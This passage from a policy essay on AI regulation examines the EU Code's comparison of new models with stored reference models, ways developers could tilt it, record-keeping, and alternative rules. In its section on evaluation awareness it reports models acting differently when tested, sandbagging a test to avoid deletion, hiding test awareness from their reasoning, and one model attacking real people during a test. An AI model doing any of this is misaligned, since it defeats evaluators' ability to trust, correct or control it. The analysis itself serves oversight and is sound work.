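If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code requires developers to reconsider the models that relied on it. This is stricter than the FDA's system, where recalling a predicate doesn't automatically cancel the clearance of devices that were compared with it. But the FDA has to agree to each comparison before the device goes on sale, whereas an AI company decides for itself that its model is similarly safe and only has to report its reasons to the AI Office.

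### How a developer could tilt the comparison

A company with several eligible references can legally choose the one that suits it, just as a kiln owner can choose baseline years. Suppose three of the company's earlier models score 50, 62 and 70 for weapons knowledge. A new model that scores 64 passes only if the company picks the model that scored 70 as the reference.

Because the Code treats each risk separately, the company could also use one reference for biology and another for cyberattacks. The new model might have a combination of abilities that no earlier model had. The benchmark for general ability and the third condition limit this but may not catch every case. In 2014, the FDA stopped accepting split predicates, a similar practice in which a manufacturer cited one device for its intended use and another for its technology. The AI Office could likewise expect a single reference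 for all risks unless the developer justifies using more.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because an easy test on which both models score 98 can't show that the new one is more capable. The AI Office would also struggle to compare companies' choices. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, GovAI notes that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Anterola and colleagues recommend a shared measurement procedure that outsiders could audit, partly because companies often rely on their own private tests.

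A less visible way to tilt the comparison is to test one model harder than the other. Scores depend on how much time, which tools and how many attempts the testers give a model. Here is another invented example:

| Model | Score in a quick test | Score in a thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 52 | 62 |
| New model | 57 | 66 |

The new model scores higher in both columns. But if the company tests the reference thoroughly and the new model quickly, the reference scores 62 and the new model scores 57, so the new model passes. Staff at the Baltimore stadiums inflated their electricity baseline in a similar way. The Code should prevent this, because it requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities.

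But those methods improve over time, which creates a problem even for an honest company. Suppose the reference model scored 62 when first assessed, but scores 70 a year later with better tools. A new model that scores 68 with the better tools would pass, even though the company accepted the reference model's risk when it thought the score was 62. The higher score is a reason to reconsider whether the reference model is safe before using it to approve anything else. An inspector should therefore ask for both scores.

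### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark comparison is of little use if a model behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one test. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

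A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so it is more telling how often awareness of the test is linked to a specific choice the model made. Anthropic's own audit, which used tools that examine a model's internal workings, found such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses this figure and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Other experiments suggest a direction, since covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers suppress a model's awareness of a test and decreases when they add to it, according to Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

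The effect on the comparison might partly cancel out if A and B recognised tests equally often, but it won't if the newer model recognises them more often. Suppose a model behaves badly in a fraction r of real tasks, recognises a fraction q of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The testers will then observe bad behaviour in a fraction r(1 − q) of their tests.

| Model | Bad behaviour in real use | Tests recognised | Bad behaviour observed in tests |
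|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| B | 8% | 60% | 3.2% |

B looks slightly safer than A, although in real use it behaves badly 60% more often.

Anthropic and UK AISI have already disagreed about a case like this. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found it the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Only the first explanation would support a claim that the newer models were safer.

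*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi et al., 2026), a study of the incident for the institute, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The study recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Under Appendix 2, a company should therefore not discard a new model's worst results on the grounds that the model knew it was in a test.

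Evaluation awareness can also lower a model's scores. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The Code requires testers to minimise the risk of such deception, but under Appendix 2 the developer has a reason to accept a low score for the new model.

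Testers have often looked for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. IAPS cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could do this only for problems of about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

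Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to deal with this. The Code provides for such access where appropriate, but a developer that declares a model similarly safe no longer has to use the outside evaluators who would use that access. The Commission could close this gap for loss of control, the risk for which a model's behaviour in tests matters most, by allowing the exemption only if outsiders have compared the model with its reference model.

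### The file an inspector would need

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. These powers help with Appendix 2 only if the developer has kept the evidence. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

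The Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. But the Code doesn't expressly require them to keep the reference model, and the duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer securely deletes them. Without the reference model, an inspector could check the developer's calculations but couldn't repeat the comparison.

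A complete file would contain:

| Item | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact versions of both models, with their safeguards and the software around them | Run the tests again, or run new ones |
| The test questions, software and settings, including time, tools and attempts allowed | Confirm that both models had the same chance to do well |
| Raw answers as well as scores | Score them again and look for deliberate failures |
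| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | See whether the company reported only the convenient results |
| The reference model's original assessment | Check what risk the company accepted at the time |
| Who chose the reference and the benchmarks, when, and what they rejected | See whether anyone chose after seeing the results |

The exact versions matter because developers often keep several versions of one model, some with fewer safeguards. Unless the versions are specified, a company could compare a heavily filtered version of B with an unfiltered version of A. The Code's glossary limits a comparison to a single version of each model but doesn't specify which one.

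A record of every run protects against selective reporting. If repeated runs of a test have a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of ten runs will on average be about 3 points below the model's true score, and the highest about 3 points above it. Without falsifying any results, a company could hide a real difference of about 6 points by reporting the new model's lowest score and the reference model's highest.

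Raw answers stay useful because methods of detecting misbehaviour improve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound, because the monitor it used may have missed some. An inspector with the original transcripts could search them again with a better monitor.

Martino Lena argues that developers' safety claims are shaped by their decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, yet developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Signatories must record their "key decisions" in assessing risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so the Commission can already ask for some of this information. The record would be more convincing if the company sent the AI Office its choice of reference and benchmarks before testing the new model.

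Keeping the reference model itself would cost very little. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The main cost would be security, since the company would have to protect the old model's weights for as long as any newer model relied on it.

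## Choosing between a comparison and another kind of rule

Under the EU's Code, an inspector could compare two stored models. Offset auditors never had anything like this, so some lessons from carbon markets matter less for AI rules and others matter more.

### How far the carbon record transfers

Small errors in carbon baselines add up to large surpluses, but that lesson is less relevant to AI, where a threshold usually just turns duties on or off. US air permits are a closer comparison because they also depend on a threshold. The owner of a cement kiln needs a permit if the kiln's emissions rise by 40 tons a year but not if they rise by 39, so the owner has a strong reason to dispute the last ton. Similarly, an AI developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop just short of a 10^26 threshold, and the model would lose very little ability.

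Inspectors can sometimes detect this behaviour from its pattern. In Gujarat, far too many of the auditors' pollution readings fell just under the legal limit. But the researchers looked at hundreds of factories, while only a few companies train models near the highest thresholds.

Adverse selection matters less where a law applies to everyone, because nobody can opt out when the baseline is strict. It is a bigger problem where developers can choose whether to use a comparison. The EU's lighter procedure for similarly safe models is optional, so the companies that use it will tend to be those whose reference model makes the new one look good.

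Comparing an AI model with a stored reference model also allows some testing errors to cancel out. If a test scores both models 5 points too high, the difference between their scores is still right, whereas an error in a carbon baseline becomes an error in the credits. This advantage disappears if one model recognises tests more often than the other, and it doesn't apply to imagined reference models.

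The small number of developers makes individual errors more serious. If a programme gives one forest 100 credits too many and another 100 too few, the errors cancel out, but if a regulator wrongly exempts a dangerous model, putting needless safeguards on a harmless one does not reduce the danger. A rule that is right on average is therefore much less useful for AI than for carbon. But a regulator with ten developers can study each far more closely than Verra can study each of its 2,000-plus projects.

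When an industry has few companies, one of them can set the baseline for all the others. A baseline that averages the best 20% would draw on only two of ten brick kilns, and on only one of five AI developers.

Mistakes are also harder to undo with AI models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. With carbon credits, an auditor can make up for false ones by cancelling valid ones. For models with downloadable weights, it would be a poor idea to copy the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy after 2017 of waiting to see whether a plant's emissions actually rose.

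### Rules that need no reference

A fixed compute threshold is the easiest rule to apply. A company knows before training whether the law will cover its model, and an inspector can check the number of operations against computing records. Its weakness is that it goes out of date. Supporters of SB 1047's performance test feared that a fixed number would come to cover too few models, while the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code feared that 10^25 operations would soon cover too many.

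Both can be right, because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve, while one meant to cover only the leading models has to rise as companies spend more. A legislature must decide which it wants before anyone can update the threshold sensibly. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU experts suggested updating the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest it and exploring thresholds based on capabilities.

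A threshold on revenue or spending is nearly as easy to audit, since companies already keep accounts. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and counts affiliates' revenue so that a company can't avoid those duties by splitting up. Revenue shows fairly well whether a company can afford a safety team, but it is a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous, especially once a small company can train a capable model for a few million dollars.

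An absolute limit fits the danger better in principle. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event every 114,155 aircraft-years. Ziosi and colleagues describe two limits used by the British nuclear industry. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The wide gap between the limits leaves room for error. A plant with an estimated risk of 1 in 20 million would still be broadly acceptable if the true risk were ten times higher.

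AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, which is only one of the things that determine how often harm occurs. They have little choice for now. Nuclear engineers have records of how often components fail, whereas AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative or come from experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Murray and colleagues try to improve on this by splitting an attack into steps, asking experts for the chance of success at each, and combining the answers in simulations. Their method begins with an estimate of the damage without AI, so it still relies on a counterfactual, even though the final limit doesn't include one. But it produces a number that can be checked against what happens. If the method predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its users know that something is wrong.

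### A cap on the total

Cap-and-trade does not require an estimate of what each firm would have emitted without it. The government caps total emissions, issues allowances that add up to the cap, and makes each firm surrender one for every tonne it emits. Firms can trade allowances. If ten kilns emit 1,000 tonnes between them and the cap is 800, the total falls by 200 tonnes whichever kilns make the cuts.

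In 1990 the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations, eventually at 8.95 million tons a year. Station owners measured the gas in their chimneys, and officials didn't need to know how much any station would have emitted otherwise. New Source Review covers the same pollutant, but it requires choosing past years as a baseline, forecasting emissions and making a judgement about demand.

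Someone still has to choose the cap, and can get it wrong. In the first phase of the EU's trading system, governments issued more allowances than companies needed, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Russia and Ukraine had a similar surplus under the Kyoto Protocol. These were serious mistakes, but anyone could see the totals, and a cap can be corrected with one decision, without preparing new files for thousands of projects.

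A cap suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The effect of computing power, however, depends on how it is divided among models. Training ten models with 10^25 operations each takes as much computing power as training one with 10^26, but the one large model will probably be more capable than any of the ten. If companies could trade permits for operations, the richest might buy most of them and train the model that the regulator feared. The cap would also have to shrink by nearly two-thirds a year if training became 2.8 times as efficient each year. Companies could also avoid the cap by training in a country without one.

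A cap on the combined risk from all developers would fit better than a comparison, because it would cover the case where ten companies each add an acceptable amount of risk but the total is too high. However, a regulator would need absolute risk estimates to set the cap and divide it among developers.

### Why comparisons remain attractive

Someone who can't estimate the chance that a model will help an attacker may still be able to show that it helps no more than last year's model. Ziosi and colleagues explain that European transport regulation uses this kind of reasoning in the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. A railway can compare a new signalling system with the accident record of the old one without first deciding how many deaths per year are tolerable.

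A comparison can also stay current without new legislation. These advantages are greatest where people already accept the risk of the existing system and have measured it for years. Neither is true of the leading AI models. A rule that compares each model with its predecessor also allows risk to increase gradually from one model to the next.

### Turning an imagined driver into numbers

A legislature that wants to use an imagined reference can publish a calculation to go with it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's help, at speeds up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause foreseeable and preventable collisions. A collision counts as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it, and an annex describes that driver in numbers.

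Suppose another car drifts towards the lane. In the simpler of the annex's two models, the driver:

- notices when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane;
- takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking;
- brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away;
- needs a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

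If the other car is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes and by about 9.5 metres more while the brakes take effect. The collision is preventable if the gap is more than about 21 metres when the driver notices. Two engineers would agree on this figure even if they might never agree on what "careful" means.

For cars that cut in, the main text of the regulation also has a rule that leaves out the driver altogether. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

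v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This amounts to a reaction time of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. With v at 10, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. (This can't be compared directly with the 21 metres, because the measurement starts later, when the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the line.)

However, the numbers in the annex may not describe a competent driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) took recordings of 38 near-crashes on American roads and replaced the real driver's braking with the response of each of the annex's models. The simpler model braked in 34 cases. In 27 of them it braked later than the real driver had, and it crashed in three. The median delay was half a second, which corresponds to 5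 metres in the example above. An automated car could then hit a vehicle that cut in 17 metres ahead, and the collision would count as unpreventable even if most drivers would have avoided it.

The test slightly favours the humans, because all of them had avoided a crash and the model could only match that or do worse. But only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes, so leaving them out probably made little difference. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers doubt that they were more careful than average.

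The annex's other model represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes gently before an emergency develops. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that fewer collisions count as unpreventable under this kind of model, which makes the rule stricter. Olleja and colleagues found this model overcautious. It braked before the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, once because of a car two lanes away.

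The regulation allows either model to be used as guidance, so "competent and careful" still has two meanings. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) reports that the outcome can also depend on how testers describe a traffic situation in numbers. Even so, researchers could find these faults because the UN had published a driver model they could run in a simulator.

In June 2026, the UN adopted wider rules for vehicles that handle all the driving, which rely more on words. The vehicle must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, and that there are no fixed test procedures. A proposed text for GlobalAutoRegs'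 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the driver a "general concept" and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. It does not presume that any one approach is better.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected in February that the standard did not define its baseline or specify how to show equivalence. In the same letter, it objected to an absolute requirement that the system "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system could always meet it. The group preferred measurable tests in specific traffic situations.

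The UN probably changed its approach because nobody can write equations for all of driving. The driver models in Regulation No. 157 cover only three motorway situations, few enough to model this way. General AI capability is at least as broad as driving. A legislature could still publish a calculation for one part of the problem, converting 2024 operations into later ones, by writing a yearly efficiency gain of 2.8 into the law. That figure might be badly wrong, but every company would have to use it, and researchers could test it.

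### The options compared

| Rule | Would two people reach the same answer? | How a company might get round it | What an auditor needs | Fit to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Almost always | Copy a larger model's abilities by distillation | Computing records | Rough, and worse with age |
| Revenue or spending threshold | Almost always | Leave the training to a smaller partner | Accounts | Poor for the model, better for the company's ability to comply |
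| Absolute capability limit | If the rule names the test | Train the model to do badly on it | The model and a secret test | Good if the test resembles the danger |
| Absolute risk limit | Rarely, for AI | Choose favourable assumptions | Every input to the estimate | Best in principle |
| Cap on total compute | Yes | Train abroad | Computing records from every developer | Poor, because the harm doesn't simply add up |
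| Preserved reference model | Unless the scores are close | Pick a convenient reference or test | Both models and the test settings | Good if the reference is safe enough |
| Imagined model with a published calculation | Yes | Lobby over the constants | The formula and its inputs | As good as the constants |

No rule is best on every criterion. The rules that are easiest to audit measure inputs such as computing operations and spending, while those that fit the danger best depend on tests or estimates that a company can influence. These trade-offs matter less when a rule has modest consequences, so a rough threshold is good enough for deciding who must file a report, but not for deciding who may release a model.

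### One clause, three ways

SB 1047's performance test in effect covered any model "as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024". A drafter could replace the imagined model with a test score, a stored model or a number of operations. The company in the earlier example finished training its model in mid-2026 with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the state has a test with 400 questions, and has chosen a real model from 2024 as its reference. Both models do better with the software and methods of 2026 than with those of 2024:

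| Model | Score with 2024 methods | Score with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model from 2024 | 70 | 77 |
| The company's model | 66 | 75 |

The three versions give different answers.

| Version | Text of the clause | Is the company's model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | A model that scores at least 70 on the state's test, using the best methods available on the day | Yes, with 75 |
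| Stored model | A model that scores at least as high as the state's reference model when officials test both in the same way | No, 75 is below 77 |
| Dated compute figure | From January 2026, a model trained with more than 2 × 10^25 operations, with a review every two years | No, by a quarter |

The frozen score correctly covers the company's model, because people in 2026 can do more with it than anyone could do with the reference in 2024. But it also covers models that haven't changed. A 2023 model that once scored 62 might reach 70 with better software, and its developer would then have new duties. The state could freeze the methods as well as the score, but the company's model would then score 66 and fall outside the rule, even though hardly anyone still uses it with the methods of 2024.

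The score is also only as reliable as the questions. If the questions leak into training data, a model may score high because it has memorised the answers. A specialised model could be dangerous despite a low score.

Comparison with the stored model gives the same result with either year's methods, and officials can add new questions when old ones leak. Its flaw is that better methods raise the standard for everyone, so the company's model escapes the rule even though it now exceeds what the reference could do in 2024, the level that worried the legislature. The result is also unreliable, because with only 400 questions a second test could easily reverse a 2-point gap.

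The state would also need a suitable model to store. If it chose xAI's Grok 3, despite its training in 2025, it would have to obtain the weights, protect them from theft and accept Grok 3's weaknesses as part of the standard. Officials could compare the company's score today with the reference model's score from 2024, but they would be using the frozen score again. The stored model would still be useful for checking that a new set of questions was as hard as the old one.

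The compute threshold requires no test. The figure of 2 × 10^25 operations is based on efficiency improving 2.2-fold each year, and with a rate of 2.8 the law would cover the company's model. The agency has to choose between these estimates, but it does so once and in public, and the company's lawyers can't substitute their own. However, coverage still doesn't depend on what a model can do, so the rule would cover a badly trained model that used 3 × 10^25 operations and scored 40.

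The figure also goes out of date between reviews. If training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year, it becomes nearly eight times as efficient in two years. Reviews can also run late, as California's update to its forest offset method did. To guard against this, the clause could halve the figure every year unless the agency publishes a reason not to.

A drafter could combine the compute figure with the frozen score. Every developer that used more than 10^25 operations would have to submit its model for the state's test, and only developers whose models scored 70 or more would have further duties. Both the company's model and the badly trained model would be tested, but only the company's would score high enough to be covered. The legislature could set the compute figure low, because a developer wrongly included at that stage would only have to submit its model for one test. The combination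 would still miss a dangerous model trained with very few operations, so officials would also need the power to test a model below the compute figure when they had reason to suspect it was dangerous.
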